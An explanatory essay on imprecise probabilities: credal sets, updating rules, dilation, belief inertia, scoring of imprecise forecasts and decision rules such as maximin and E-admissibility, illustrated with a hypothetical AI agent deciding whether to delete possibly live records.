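An agent may have no preference between two options because it thinks they are equally good, or because it cannot compare them. The philosopher Mark Kaplan calls the first indifference and the second indecision. A small improvement to one option can often show which it is. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs should take whichever one offers an extra $10 a year, but someone who cannot decide between a career in law and one in music will probably still be undecided after such an offer.

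The records agent can be in either position. At a credence of 0.04 in N, deleting and asking both have an expected utility of 6. If a faster reply makes asking worth 6.1, the agent should ask. With the earlier credal set, which ran from 0.001 to 0.2, the expected utility of deleting ranges from 9.9 down to −10. Raising the value of asking to 6.1 then makes almost no difference, because deleting is still better than asking at one end of the range and worse at the other.

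An agent with precise credences and utilities cannot be undecided in this sense. Each option has a single expected utility, so when the agent compares two options, either one option's is higher or the two are equal. For the same reason, the agent must be willing to take at least one side of any bet, however little it knows about the subject.

A single choice cannot show whether an agent preferred an option or picked it arbitrarily, but the agent's response to small improvements in the options can. This is a problem for some defenders of precision, who reply that an agent has to do something and that its choice reveals which option it considers at least as good. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield offers a better reply, that the evidence always supports some precise credence but real agents may lack the computing power to find it. This is plausible when the evidence is plentiful and complicated,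 but less so for an urn whose contents nobody has described, where more computation would not obviously help.

A second-order distribution would remove the indecision, but the agent has to choose that distribution too. If it spreads its credence evenly over values from 0.001 to 0.2, the average is about 0.10, so it should ask. If it spreads it evenly over the logarithms of those values, the average is about 0.038, so it should delete the records. This is the cube problem again, now applied to the second-order distribution. The range is also a choice that can affect the decision. If its upper end were 0.03 instead of 0.2, the agent should delete the records at every credence in the range.

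## How do sets of probabilities represent ignorance, and how do they learn?

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. Suppose the records agent's evidence rules out credences in N below 0.01 or above 0.3 but gives it no reason to prefer any value in between. Its credal set then has one member for each value of P(N) from 0.01 to 0.3. The set is closed because it includes its endpoints, and convex because it includes every weighted average of its members.

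The term "credal set" comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi. Elga argues against such sets in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, but quotes Levi's reason for wanting them, which is that a definite number can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the available evidence. Joyce compares a credal set to a committee whose members all have precise credences. The agent believes whatever the whole committee agrees on, and has no settled view where the members disagree.

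The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. N has a lower probability of 0.01 and an upper probability of 0.3. The probabilities of N and F add up to 1 in each member, so F has a lower probability of 0.7 and an upper probability of 0.99. The lower expectation of an option is its smallest expected value over the set.

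| Option | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Act | −20 | 9 |
| Partly act | −7.5 | 7 |
| Ask first | 6 | 6 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

Walley interprets these bounds as prices. The agent would pay up to 0.01 points for a ticket that pays 1 point if the records are live, and would sell one for 0.3 points or more. At prices in between, it can refuse to trade.

Jon Williamson objects that the bounds may look as arbitrary as a single number would, and concludes that we should go no further than a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a model of belief needs only as much detail as its purpose requires, and that some purposes require more than one number.

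A convex set can also fail to preserve agreement that two things are independent. Suppose one adviser thinks that each of two systems has a 1/3 chance of being live, another thinks that each has a 2/3 chance, and both consider the systems independent. A convex set that contains both opinions also contains their average. On the average, each system has a 1/2 chance of being live, but the chance that both are live is 5/18, not the 1/4 that independence requires. The extra members don't matter for calculating expected utilities. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that two sets always give the same ranges of expected utility if adding the averages of their members makes the sets identical.

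### Relations that intervals lose

Keeping only an interval for each event, and not the set of probabilities behind it, loses information that the agent may need. Suppose a company keeps two batches of records on one server, so that either both are live or both are copies. Deleting the first batch has an expected utility between −20 and 9. Deleting the second frees slightly more space, which adds one point, so its expected utility is between −19 and 10. The agent could not rank the options from these overlapping intervals alone. But under every probability in the set, deleting the second batch has an expected utility exactly one point higher, so an agent that keeps the set can rank it first.

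The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example. If an agent knows nothing about a coin's bias, heads and tails both have the interval from 0 to 1, but the intervals don't record that the two probabilities must add up to 1, or that heads on the first toss is at least as likely as heads on both of the first two.

Knowing the probability interval for every event may not be enough to determine the set of distributions. Suppose a system may hold copies, live records with a backup, or live records without one, and the agent knows only that live records are at least as likely to have a backup as not. "Live without a backup" then has a probability between 0 and 1/2, and each of the other two cases could have any probability from 0 to 1. The larger set of all distributions that give "live without a backup" at most 1/2 has the same interval for every event. But it includes a distribution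 that gives 1/2 to "live without a backup" and 0 to "live with a backup", which contradicts what the agent knows. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) therefore treats expectations as more fundamental than the probabilities of events. The bounds on expectations always determine the intervals for events, but the intervals may not determine those bounds unless the set contains only one distribution.

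### Belief functions

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a theory of belief functions, which one can read as a special case of credal sets. The agent divides a total mass of 1 among sets of possibilities, and it can leave mass on a set without dividing it among the members. The belief in an event is the total mass on sets wholly inside it, and its plausibility is the total mass on sets that overlap it. *Calculating Uncertainty Intervals From Conditional Convex Sets of Probabilities* (2013) discusses the interpretation of belief and plausibility as lower and upper probabilities.

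For example, the records agent could put a mass of 0.7 on F, 0.01 on N, and 0.29 on "F or N". The belief in N is then 0.01 and its plausibility is 0.3, as in the credal set above. Wyeth and Hutter treat missing probability as ignorance in the same way, by assigning it to all the symbols together.

Masses can reproduce any interval when there are only two possibilities, but they cannot reproduce every credal set when there are three or more. For example, no assignment of masses yields the set in which a backup is at least as likely as no backup, because masses determine only an interval for the probability of each event.

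Dempster also proposed his own rule for learning. Suppose the agent puts half its mass on copies and half on "live", undivided between systems with and without a backup. It then learns that the system is not a live one without a backup. Dempster's rule moves the whole "live" half to "live with a backup", so copies keep a probability of exactly 1/2. But some of that half may have belonged to the case the agent has just ruled out. If it all did, the system must hold copies. If the agent instead updates on every possible division of the "live" half, the probability of copies ranges from 1/2 to 1. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) proves that the intervals from Dempster's rule always lie inside those from this more cautious method.

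### Updating member by member

The standard method is the cautious one, in which the agent conditions each member of its credal set on the evidence and keeps the results as its new set. A recent edit is 25 times as likely on a live system as on a copy, so finding one raises the lowest probability that the system is live from 0.01 to about 0.20, and the highest from 0.3 to about 0.91. The interval is now wider, but the agent has still learned something useful, because asking is now better than deleting under every member. A second, independent sign of the same strength narrows the interval to between 0.86 and 0.996.

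Regularity has different effects depending on whether it applies to the lower or the upper probability. Suppose N has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 0.3. The member that gives N zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so after one edit the interval runs from 0 to 0.91, and after a thousand edits it runs from 0 to almost 1. Excluding 0 while keeping every positive value below 0.3 does not help, because however many edits the agent finds, some members started low enough to remain close to zero. N therefore needs a positive lower probability if evidence is to move the whole range. A positive upper probability does less for learning, but it already affects how the agent evaluates its options, because it determines the lower expectation of deleting, which is −20 whether the range starts at 0.01 or at 0.

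A different difficulty arises when the agent observes an event whose lower probability is 0, because members of the set that give the event probability 0 cannot be conditioned on it. *An efficient algorithm for estimating state sequences in imprecise hidden Markov models* (2012) compares two ways to proceed. With natural extension, the agent gives up all opinions except that the event happened. With regular extension, it drops the members that gave the event probability 0 and conditions the rest. The two methods agree if the event's lower probability is positive.

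An example in *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) shows how much the choice between natural and regular extension can matter. Somebody throws two coins that always match, and the agent knows nothing else about them. The first coin lands heads. That event had a lower probability of 0, so natural extension allows any probability for heads on the second coin. But every distribution in the set that gave heads on the first coin a positive probability also made a match certain, so regular extension gives heads on the second coin a probability of 1. Regular extension is clearly better here, because it uses the agent's knowledge that the coins match.

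If the event's upper probability is also 0, all the distributions in the set are discarded, and *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) instead uses conditional beliefs that the modeller stated separately. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) explains why such beliefs can be definite. For example, if two quantities follow a joint normal distribution, each exact value of the first has probability zero, but the second is still normally distributed given that value. Stating conditional beliefs separately is also Popper and Rényi's solution for single distributions, and it has the same limits here.

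### Dilation

Learning can also widen the agent's interval for an event, whatever the agent learns. One example uses a fair coin and a proposition X about which the agent knows nothing. In Roger White's version, somebody who knows whether X is true writes the true statement, "X" or "not X", on the heads side of the coin and the false one on the tails side. The agent cannot tell which side is heads. After the toss, it sees "X" facing up, so it learns Y, the claim that the coin landed heads if and only if X is true.

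Let x be one member's probability for X. The coin is fair and has no connection with X, so

P(Y) = P(heads and X) + P(tails and not X) = x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2.

It follows that

P(heads | Y) = (x/2) / (1/2) = x.

After learning Y, each member of the credal set therefore gives heads the same probability, x, that it gave X. If x ranges from 0 to 1 across the set, the credence in heads spreads from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. If the agent had seen "not X" instead, each member's probability for heads would have become 1 − x, which covers the same interval. Theorists call this widening dilation.

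The calculation also applies when the agent knows something about X. If the records agent learns that a fair coin landed heads if and only if the records are live, its credence in heads moves from 1/2 to between 0.01 and 0.3. This makes sense because the records are probably copies, so the coin probably landed tails. The result seems strange only when the agent has no idea whether the evidence favors heads or tails.

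White thinks dilation shows that something is wrong with imprecise credences. The side that came up seems to have no bearing on whether a fair coin landed heads. The agent also knows in advance that its credence in heads will spread over the whole interval from 0 to 1, and Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle requires current credences to match those one expects to have later. So it seems that the agent's credence in heads should already be that interval before it looks, even though it knows the coin is fair.

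Joyce replies that Y is relevant to the toss. An agent that was sure of X would take Y as proof of heads, and an agent that was sure X was false would take it as proof of tails. Y is irrelevant only to an agent whose credence in X is exactly 1/2, and the evidence does not support that credence over any other. Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum add that learning an "if and only if" statement such as Y is confusing even with precise credences. Someone who is 90% sure of X should become 90% sure of heads on learning Y, and few people would expect that either.

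The reply to the argument from Reflection is that the interval is a poor summary of the agent's belief. After learning Y, every member of the set gives heads the same probability it gives X. After learning that Y is false, every member gives heads the same probability it gives not X. If the agent then discovers that X is true, it becomes certain of heads in the first case and of tails in the second. The two states of belief are therefore opposites, although the interval for heads is the same in both. Each member also satisfies Reflection individually. If it gives X probability x, its probability for heads is equally likely to become x or 1 − x, and these average 1/2. Topey nevertheless argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that Joyce's account leads to inconsistent beliefs unless its defenders find a compelling reason to reject Reflection.

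A result that Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman proved in 1993 supports Joyce on relevance. As Gong and Meng report it, one event can dilate another only if the credal set contains a distribution on which the two are independent. This is because dilation requires one member for which the evidence lowers the event's probability and another for which the evidence raises it. Moving gradually from the first member to the second, one must pass a distribution for which the evidence makes no difference. In White's example this is the member with x = 1/2. Since dilation occurs only when members disagree about whether the evidence counts for or against the event, it is a sign that the agent doesn't know which is true, and it seems reasonable for a state of belief to record this.

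Some theorists have looked for other ways to update. Gong and Meng study Dempster's rule and a "geometric" rule, which both give narrower intervals than conditioning every member of the set, although dilation can still occur under either. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives dilation as one reason to explore rules that narrow beliefs instead. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) keeps dilation at the lower levels of a hierarchy of credences but argues that the highest level effectively removes it. The coin example shows a problem that a narrower rule can create. Suppose the agent puts half its mass on heads and half on tails and leaves X entirely open. When it learns Y, Dempster's rule moves the first half to "heads and X" and the second to "tails and not X". Heads stays at 1/2, as White wants. But X now also has a probability of exactly 1/2,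 and it would have had the same probability if Y had been false. The agent has formed a precise opinion about X from the toss of an unrelated coin, which is harder to defend than dilation.

Part of White's worry remains, because dilation can make free information unwelcome, as it did with Ellsberg's bets. Suppose a ticket costs 4 points and pays 10 if the coin landed heads. Before the agent looks, the ticket's expected value is 5 points. After it looks, the expected value ranges from 0 to 10, whichever side came up. An agent that judges options by their lowest expected value would buy the ticket before looking but refuse it afterwards, so it would rather not look. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has negative expected value for an agent with precise credences who maximises expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that dilation partly undermines this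 result for credal sets. The problem depends as much on the agent's decision rule as on its beliefs, and some updating rules avoid it by keeping later choices consistent with earlier plans.

### Belief inertia

A credal set can also be so wide that the agent learns nothing. If P(N) can be anything from 0 to 1, finding a recent edit doesn't narrow that range, because the members at 0 and 1 don't move and the members in between still fill the gap. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia, and Levi discussed it in 1980.

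Excluding 0 and 1 does not solve it, and neither does moving from single hypotheses to long-run rates. Suppose an agent wants to predict whether its next use will cause harm. A common choice of prior for an unknown rate is a Beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, α and β. They act like α earlier harmful uses and β earlier harmless ones. After k harmful uses in n, the probability that the next use is harmful is

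(k + α) / (n + α + β).

Laplace's rule is the case in which α and β are both 1. After 98 harmless uses and no harmful ones, it gives a probability of 1/100 that the next use will be harmful. But a prior with α = 9,800 and β = 1 gives about 0.99, because 98 real uses count for little against 9,800 imaginary harmful ones. Another 10,000 harmless uses would bring this prior's prediction down to about 0.49, but other Beta priors have an α of a million or a billion. So although each prior's prediction changes with the data, the predictions of an agent that admits all Beta priors range over every value between 0 and 1, however much data it has.

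This did not trouble Walley, who regarded complete ignorance as a trivial state of belief of little practical use and noted that priors close to it can still lead to reasonable conclusions. Susanna Rinard goes further and denies that complete ignorance is ever a legitimate state of belief. Another proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Nic Wilson and Marco Cattaneo, is to drop members of the set that made the evidence extremely improbable.

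Dropping members would help the records agent if its initial range for N ran from 0 to 0.3. Suppose it discards every member that gave the evidence less than 1% of the probability that the best member gave it. After two independent signs as strong as a recent edit, this removes every member whose initial P(N) was below about 0.0014. The lower probability of N then rises to about 0.47 instead of staying at 0. But the 1% cut-off is another arbitrary number, and a cut-off of 0.5% would have kept the member at zero. The rule also cannot help until the agent has seen evidence that is more likely under some hypotheses than others.

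### Learning from a limited set of priors

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model limits the set in advance. Walley, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, introduces it with a bag of marbles whose colours nobody has listed. For two outcomes, the model includes the Beta priors in which α and β add up to a fixed number s. (For more outcomes it uses Dirichlet distributions, which generalise Beta distributions.) If an outcome has occurred a times in n observations, its probability on the next observation has

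- a lower bound of a / (n + s)
- an upper bound of (a + s) / (n + s).

One can think of s as a number of extra observations whose results the agent has not seen. The lower bound comes from assuming that none of them was the outcome in question, and the upper bound from assuming that all of them were. In Bernard's version of the marbles example, one of the first six marbles drawn is red. With s = 2, the probability that the next marble is red is between 1/8 and 3/8.

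Before any draws, the interval runs from 0 to 1, as complete ignorance requires, and it narrows with each observation. After n observations its width is s / (n + s), so the first s observations halve it. The model can start with this interval and still learn because it does not represent complete ignorance about everything. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (2014) uses the term "near-ignorance" for a related model, since someone still has to choose a parameter. Updating also has to use regular extension, because every possible first draw has a lower probability of 0. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* points out that natural extension would give only uninformative results.

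Another advantage is that the bounds, unlike an even split of credence, do not depend on how finely the agent divides the alternatives. If the agent has observed n systems and all were copies, the upper probability that the next one is live is s / (n + s), whether the agent distinguishes one kind of copy or 25.

For the agent with 98 harmless uses, s = 2 gives a probability of harm between 0 and 2/100, or 0.02. This upper bound depends heavily on s. Bernard gives 1 and 2 as the usual values. One reason to choose at least 1 is that the bounds then include the probabilities given by several standard Bayesian priors and match certain confidence limits from classical statistics. If s is too large, the agent hardly learns. At s = 10, for example, the upper bound after 98 harmless uses is 0.093.

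*A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) concludes that the model with s = 2 learns too fast when some kind of failure has never occurred. An agent that has never caused harm is in this position. For the records agent, the upper probability of a live system falls below the threshold of 0.04 after it has encountered 49 systems, all of them copies. From then on, deleting has a higher expected utility than asking under every member of the set.

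Fixing s assumes that no reasonable prior deserves more weight than a few observations. Like Laplace's rule, the model also makes the stronger assumption that past and future cases are random samples from the same population, or at least that their order carries no information. That assumption may fail if all 98 harmless uses were on copies and the next one is on a live system. An agent that counted uses on live systems separately would have n = 0, so its probability of harm there would range from 0 to 1.

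The model doesn't determine whether to count the new use with the old ones, but the agent could include its uncertainty about this. Suppose it puts the probability that the next system is like the previous ones between 0.7 and 0.99, and knows nothing about the chance of harm if it is not. The upper probability of harm is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.314. As harmless uses on copies accumulate, the 0.02 shrinks towards zero, but the total never falls below 0.3. To reduce it further, the agent needs evidence about whether this system is like the others.

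### Rewarding honest ranges

Developers need a way to evaluate the ranges an agent states. For single probabilities, they can use a scoring rule, which grades a forecast once the outcome is known. A rule is strictly proper if a forecaster expects the best score only by reporting its true credence. Suppose the penalty for a forecast q is (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it doesn't. A forecaster with a credence of 0.6 in rain expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6, 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.4 for reporting 1, so it has a reason to report its true credence.

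Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no numerical scoring rule for imprecise forecasts is strictly proper. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (2016), Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version to argue against Joyce, who wants both to judge credences by their accuracy and to allow imprecise ones.

A simple case of the conflict follows from Singh and colleagues' definition, which requires an honest report to have at least as high an expected score as any other report under every probability in the forecaster's set, and a higher one under at least one. Suppose one forecaster's credence in rain is exactly 0.6 and another's ranges from 0.5 to 0.7. For the first, the report "0.6" must have a higher expected score than "0.5 to 0.7" when the probability of rain is 0.6. The second forecaster's set also contains 0.6, so "0.5 to 0.7" must have at least as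 high an expected score as "0.6" at that same probability, and no scoring rule can satisfy both requirements. Singh and colleagues also prove that if an honest report is only required never to have a lower expected score than another report, every report must get the same score, which makes the score useless.

Singh and colleagues solve this by giving the forecaster a share of the payoff from the decision made with the forecast. After receiving the report, the decision-maker randomly chooses how much weight to give each extreme member of the set, having announced beforehand only how likely each choice of weights is. Any extreme member might then affect the decision, so leaving one out or inventing one lowers the forecaster's expected reward. Singh and colleagues prove that this makes honest reporting strictly best. A fixed rule would not be enough. If the decision-maker always averaged the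 members, the forecaster could report the average alone and lose nothing, and if the decision-maker always assumed the worst, members that never produce the worst case would make no difference.

Announcing the weights avoids the impossibility theorem by giving a forecaster with a range of credences a way to rank the possible reports. The forecaster has to accept those weights when it evaluates its own prospects, and it may refuse if it objects in principle to averaging its credences. Other proposals offer weaker guarantees. Singh and colleagues report that Christian Fröhlich and Robert Williamson (2024) score forecasts for a decision-maker who assumes the worst, and that under the resulting rule honesty is never worse than lying but is not always better. Fröhlich and Williamson also found that scoring well and being well calibrated, which go together for precise forecasts, do not always go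 together for imprecise ones.

The randomised score also depends on the report only through the action it leads to, so it needs decisions in which small differences in credence change the best action. The records table is too coarse for this, because reported credences of 0.01 and 0.03 in N both lead to deletion and so to the same payoff.

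## How should an agent choose when its probabilities are imprecise?

Suppose the records agent's credal set still has one member for each value of P(N) from 0.01 to 0.3. Acting is best for members with P(N) below 0.04 and asking is best for those with P(N) above it, so the agent needs a rule for choosing when the best option depends on the member.

### The main rules applied to the records

The worst-case rule chooses the option with the highest lower expectation. Statisticians call it Gamma-maximin, and economists call it maximin expected utility. The lower expectations are −20 for acting, −7.5 for partly acting, 6 for asking and 0 for declining, so the agent asks. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares the rule to a game against an opponent who picks whichever distribution in the set is worst for the agent.

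A best-case rule considers only the upper expectations, so it chooses to act and delete the records, for 9 points. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that puts a weight α on the best case and 1 − α on the worst. Acting then scores 9α − 20(1 − α), or 29α − 20, which is more than 6 only if the agent is optimistic enough to set α above 26/29, or about 0.90.

Minimax regret, a rule that goes back to Savage, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret under a given probability is how far its expected utility falls short of the best option's under that probability.

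| Option | Regret if P(N) = 0.01 | Regret if P(N) = 0.3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 26 | 26 |
| Partly act | 2 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Ask first | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Decline | 9 | 6 | 9 |

Under minimax regret the agent asks here too, but it may partly act instead if the range is narrower. With P(N) between 0.01 and 0.07, the largest regret is 2 for partly acting and 3 for either acting or asking. If the company then forbids the agent to delete everything, the largest regret from asking falls to 1, because the best alternative at 0.01 is worth less. Partly acting still has a regret of 2 at 0.07, so the agent switches to asking. An awkward feature of the rule is that removing an option the agent was not going to choose can change its choice.

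Other rules only eliminate options. Maximality eliminates an option if some single alternative has a higher expected utility under every member of the set. It eliminates declining, because asking always beats it. It keeps partly acting, which beats asking when P(N) is below 0.03 and beats acting when P(N) is above 0.05. The agent is left with acting, partly acting and asking.

E-admissibility, which Good and Levi proposed, keeps only options that are best under at least one probability in the set. It drops partly acting, because either acting or asking is better at every probability. Troffaes gives a reason to prefer this stricter test. If an agent tosses a fair coin to choose between acting and asking, its expected score is 8 points if the records are copies and −42 if they are live, in each case half a point better than partly acting. When the agent may randomise like this, maximality also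 drops partly acting, and Troffaes notes that the two rules then always agree.

The worst-case rule can choose an option that E-admissibility rules out. In Troffaes's example, the probability of heads is between 28% and 70%. One option pays 2.35 however the coin lands, another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a third pays 4 on tails only. The worst-case rule picks the sure 2.35, because the lowest expected payoffs of the other two are 2.28 and 1.2. But E-admissibility rules it out, because at every probability in the range, one of the other two has an expected payoff of at least 2.4. The agent could guarantee an expected payoff of 2.4 without knowing the probability by choosing the second option 80% of the time and the third 20% of the time.

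Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that the worst-case rule, maximality and E-admissibility all reject an option if another is better under every probability in the set, and reduce to maximising expected utility if the set has one member. The rules differ in how many options they allow. With maximality or E-admissibility, narrowing the set can only shorten the list of acceptable options. If the agent learns that P(N) is at most 0.03, E-admissibility, which had allowed both acting and asking, allows only acting, while the worst-case rule switches from requiring the agent to ask to requiring it to act.

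A system that must act needs another rule to choose among the options that E-admissibility leaves. For example, it could apply the worst-case rule to those options alone, in which case it would ask.

### What Gilboa and Schmeidler proved

The worst-case rule has an axiomatic foundation much like the one Savage gave expected utility. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) start from preferences between options that assign a lottery with known odds to each state of the world. They keep the familiar axioms that the agent can compare any two options, that its preferences are transitive and have no sudden jumps, and that it never prefers an option that is worse in every state.

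Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the independence axiom. Under the usual axiom, an agent that prefers f to g must also prefer a mixture of f with any third option h to the same mixture of g with h. Their weaker version, certainty-independence, requires this only when h is constant, meaning that it gives the same lottery in every state. They also add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which an agent that is indifferent between two options finds any mixture of them at least as good as either.

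One of their examples shows why the change matters. An urn holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportion, and an agent is indifferent between a bet on red and a bet on black. The two bets can be mixed by drawing a ball and then tossing a fair coin to decide which colour wins. The mixed bet wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains, so an agent that dislikes ambiguity will prefer it to either of the original bets.

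Full independence forbids an agent that is indifferent between a bet on red and a bet on black from preferring a half-and-half mixture of the two. Under that axiom, the agent must remain indifferent when each bet is mixed half-and-half with black, and mixing black with black just gives the bet on black. Certainty-independence doesn't require this step because it covers only mixtures with a constant bet, one that pays the same whatever happens, and a bet on black isn't constant. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that full independence doesn't account for hedging, which here means combining two bets so that one pays when the other does not.

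"Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior" (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) proves that an agent's preferences satisfy the paper's axioms if and only if there is a utility function and a closed, convex set of probabilities such that the agent ranks options by their lowest expected utility across the set. Unless the agent is indifferent between all options, the set is unique.

The theorem gives the records agent only limited support. It derives the set from the agent's preferences, so the set can reflect the agent's caution as well as its evidence. Two agents with the same evidence can satisfy all the axioms and still have different sets. The theorem therefore does not show that an agent whose evidence supports a range of 0.01 to 0.3 should minimise over exactly that range. It also assumes uncertainty aversion, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein would call a mistake. Finally, it assumes that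 the agent can compare any two options, so an agent that is undecided between two options, in Kaplan's sense, violates the first axiom.

### Two bets that guarantee a gain

Elga argues that no rule for choosing with imprecise credences is acceptable, and concludes that a perfectly rational agent must have precise credences. Suppose an agent's credence in a proposition H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Someone offers it bet A and then immediately offers it bet B. The agent knows in advance that both offers are coming, learns nothing about H in between, and cares only about money.

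| Choice | If H is true | If H is false | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bets | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bet A only | −10 | 15 | −5 |
| Bet B only | 15 | −10 | −7.5 |
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with a precise credence in H accepts bet A if that credence is below 0.6 and bet B if it is above 0.4, so it always takes at least one. Elga argues that refusing both is irrational because taking both gains 5 dollars whether or not H is true. But when maximality and E-admissibility are applied to one offer at a time, they allow an agent with imprecise credences to refuse A and then B. A worst-case agent that considers each offer separately must refuse both, since each bet on its own has a negative lower expectation.

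A stricter rule could prevent this. For example, the agent might bet as if its credence were 0.45, the midpoint of its range. Elga replies that such a rule defeats the purpose of imprecise credences. If the evidence is too vague to justify a credence of 0.45, it is also too vague to require the agent to value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45.

Elga also considers three ways of linking the two choices. An agent that refuses A could narrow its credence in H to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that it then accepts B. But this would be like people becoming more confident of rain merely because they had decided to wear a poncho. Alternatively, the agent could plan to accept B if it refuses A, or it could count refusing both bets as irrational even though each refusal is acceptable. Elga answers both of these proposals with the case of Sally, who is offered B in two situations. In one she has already refused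 A, and in the other nobody ever offered it to her. She cares only about money, and her beliefs and the amounts she could win or lose from now on are the same in both situations, so Elga concludes that rationality cannot require her to take B in only one of them.

The worst-case rule gives a better answer if the agent predicts its own later choice. Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich pointed this out, and Elga accepted it in a correction, *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012). If the agent has accepted A, it will take B as well, because holding both guarantees 5, while refusing B leaves a worst-case expectation of −5. If it has refused A, it will also refuse B and end up with 0. The agent therefore accepts A and then B. However, such an agent will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information.

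In *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, Bradley (2019) examines other replies to Elga. Under Rohan Sud's rule, the agent looks ahead and avoids steps that belong to a bad sequence. In Sarah Moss's theory, the agent identifies with one member of its credal set and rarely switches to another between choices made close together. Susanna Rinard holds that it is indeterminate whether the agent may refuse either bet, but that it definitely may not refuse both, because no member of the set permits this.

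All three handle Elga's bets, but Bradley finds that they cannot permit Ellsberg's common choices in sequence. Suppose the agent chooses between bets I and II on one draw from the urn, and then between III and IV on another draw, with each win worth 1 point. Let b be the probability of black. Choosing I and IV has an expected value of 1/3 + 2/3 = 1. Choosing I and III is worth 4/3 − b, which is more than 1 if b is below 1/3. Choosing II and IV is worth b + 2/3, which is more than 1 if b is above 1/3. So no probability in the set makes I and IV better than every other pair, and a tiny bonus on bet II would break the tie at exactly 1/3 in favor of II and IV. Bradley objects that these theories give up one of the main reasons for having imprecise credences. Someone who thinks Ellsberg's choices are mistaken can accept that loss, but also has less reason to use a credal set.

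A more direct reply is that the agent should choose a plan for the whole sequence. Taking both bets is better than taking neither under every probability in the set, so the worst-case rule, maximality and E-admissibility all reject the plan of refusing both. The worst-case rule selects taking both. In Bradley's problem, it permits either I and IV or II and III, since each of these plans is worth exactly 1 under every probability, while the other two combinations could be worth as little as 2/3. The agent might still abandon its plan partway through, but Elga's case of Sally is less of a problem for an artificial agent than for a theory of perfect rationality. Developers who care about the total result of a sequence have a good reason to build an agent that carries out its plans, even if the agent would see no reason to do so at the last step.

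*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele accept rules that merely permit the agent to refuse both bets. The encyclopedia adds that if Elga's argument worked, a similar one would show that no two goods are ever incommensurable, which seems too strong.

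Precise credences still have one practical advantage. Suppose two copies of an agent each receive one of the offers, and neither knows about the other. If they share a precise credence, at least one will accept. If they instead share a credal set and follow the worst-case rule, both will refuse, because neither can plan for an offer it doesn't know about.

### Guarding against a wrong model

Every rule so far considers only the probabilities inside the credal set. That suits ambiguity, but it helps less when an agent worries about misspecification, because the true probabilities may then lie outside the set. Engineers and economists have developed methods of robust choice for this problem, which start from a reference model and consider departures from it. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) describes a decision maker who fears distortions of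 an approximating model, and uses relative entropy to limit their size.

The relative entropy of p with respect to q, written R(p‖q), is the average under p of ln(p/q). It is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as p moves away from q. In Hansen and Sargent's multiplier criterion, the value of an option with payoff u is

V = min over p of { E_p(u) + λR(p‖q) }.

One can again imagine an opponent who picks p to hurt the agent, but who now has to pay for moving away from the reference model q. The number λ is the price. A low λ makes distortions cheap, so it represents a greater fear that the model is wrong. Solving the minimisation gives

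V = −λ ln E_q(e^(−u/λ)).

Suppose the records agent's reference model gives N a probability of 0.01, so that acting has an expected utility of 9.

| λ | Act | Partly act | Ask first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.30 | 6.85 | 6 | Act |
| 50 | 6.90 | 6.65 | 6 | Act |
| 40 | 5.76 | 6.52 | 6 | Partly act |
| 20 | −8.12 | 5.38 | 6 | Ask first |

When λ is 50, the opponent's best choice against acting is to raise P(N) to about 0.07. An ordinary expected-utility agent with that probability would ask. The robust agent still deletes the records, because a probability that far from its reference model carries a penalty of 3.85 points. As λ grows without limit, the agent goes back to trusting its model completely.

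Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues extend this to a set Q of models that the agent can defend on substantive grounds. The agent takes the worst case over Q and also considers distorted versions of each model in Q, at a penalty, which they describe as a "protective belt". The size of Q represents ambiguity, and λ separately represents the fear of misspecification.

Suppose the agent's models put P(N) between 0.005 and 0.02. The worst-case rule gives acting a value of 8, so the agent deletes the records. On Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues' account, this agent is neutral towards misspecification, however cautious it is about choosing between its models. Adding a penalty with λ = 50 lowers the value of acting to 3.99 and that of partly acting to 5.81, so the agent asks, even though deletion is the best option under every one of its models.

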